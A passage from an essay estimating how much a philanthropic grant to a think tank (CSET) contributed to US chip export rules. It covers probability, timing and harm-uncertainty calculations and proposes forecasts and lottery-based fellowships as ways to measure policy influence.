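An observer would see the same grant and the same rule in both cases. The cases differ only in how likely the rule was without the grant, which nobody can observe. If the rule passes, the chance that it needed the grant is 10/60, or 17%, in the first case and 40/60, or 67%, in the second, assuming the grant could only help.

Timing can change the answer as much as the odds do. A rule that lasts ten years and would never have existed otherwise costs $55 million per year of operation at the $550 million price. Now suppose that the rule would have come a year later anyway, so that the grant bought a 10% chance of one extra year:

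$$\frac{\$55 \text{ million}}{0.10 \times 1 \text{ year}} = \$550 \text{ million per year}$$

That is ten times worse, but a grant certain to bring the rule forward by a year would again cost $55 million per year, the same as a 10% chance of a ten-year rule. The extra year may also be worth more than an average one, as it probably was just before the Soviet Union broke up. Revocation also raises the cost per year. If the rule lasted only 15 months, about as long as Biden's order, the $550 million price would come to $440 million per year.

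All this assumes that the rule did good. If it did harm, the grant that looked like better value was the worse one, because it made the harm 40 percentage points more likely instead of 10. Uncertainty about whether a policy will do good or harm, which worried Muehlhauser, also raises the prices. If the rule has a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is half that of a rule certain to do good, so the prices double to $1.1 billion and $275 million.

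Counting the whole grant as the cost of one rule is unfair to CSET, which also produced translations, briefings and trained staff. But Open Philanthropy eventually granted CSET $101.9 million, and using that total would nearly double every figure.

### Evidence that would settle attribution

The most useful evidence would be RAND's text for Biden's order and the White House's successive drafts, which would show which clauses RAND wrote first and which ones officials changed. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can request records from Biden's White House from January 2030, although a former president may restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years after leaving office. RAND could publish its own drafts sooner if its agreements with the government allow it.

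Officials' memoirs could explain what the drafts leave out, such as why the White House decided to restrict chip sales to every buyer in China. Passages that go against the writer's interest would be the most believable, such as a former CSET researcher writing that the decision came from someone else. Accounts from Commerce Department staff with no connection to CSET would be stronger evidence than several from its alumni.

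Before making a grant, funders could ask independent forecasters how likely a rule is with and without the grant, then publish the answers later as some evidence of influence. The forecasts would not reveal the true odds, but they would prevent people from choosing between estimates such as 50% and 20% after learning whether the rule was adopted.

Funders could also give out support in ways that allow comparisons. A fellowship with more good finalists than places could fill its last places by lottery, then follow those chosen and those not chosen for several years. It would need about 60 people in each group, and therefore several cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 90% of one group and 70% of the other stayed in policy work. Fellowships could also rotate host offices. TechCongress already avoids sending the same office a fellow two years in a row, so researchers could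 compare an office's bills, hearings and letters in years with and without a fellow. A single think tank or export rule can't be tested this way, but a funder supporting several think tanks could start their grants at different times on different subjects and check whether policy changed first on the subjects funded first.
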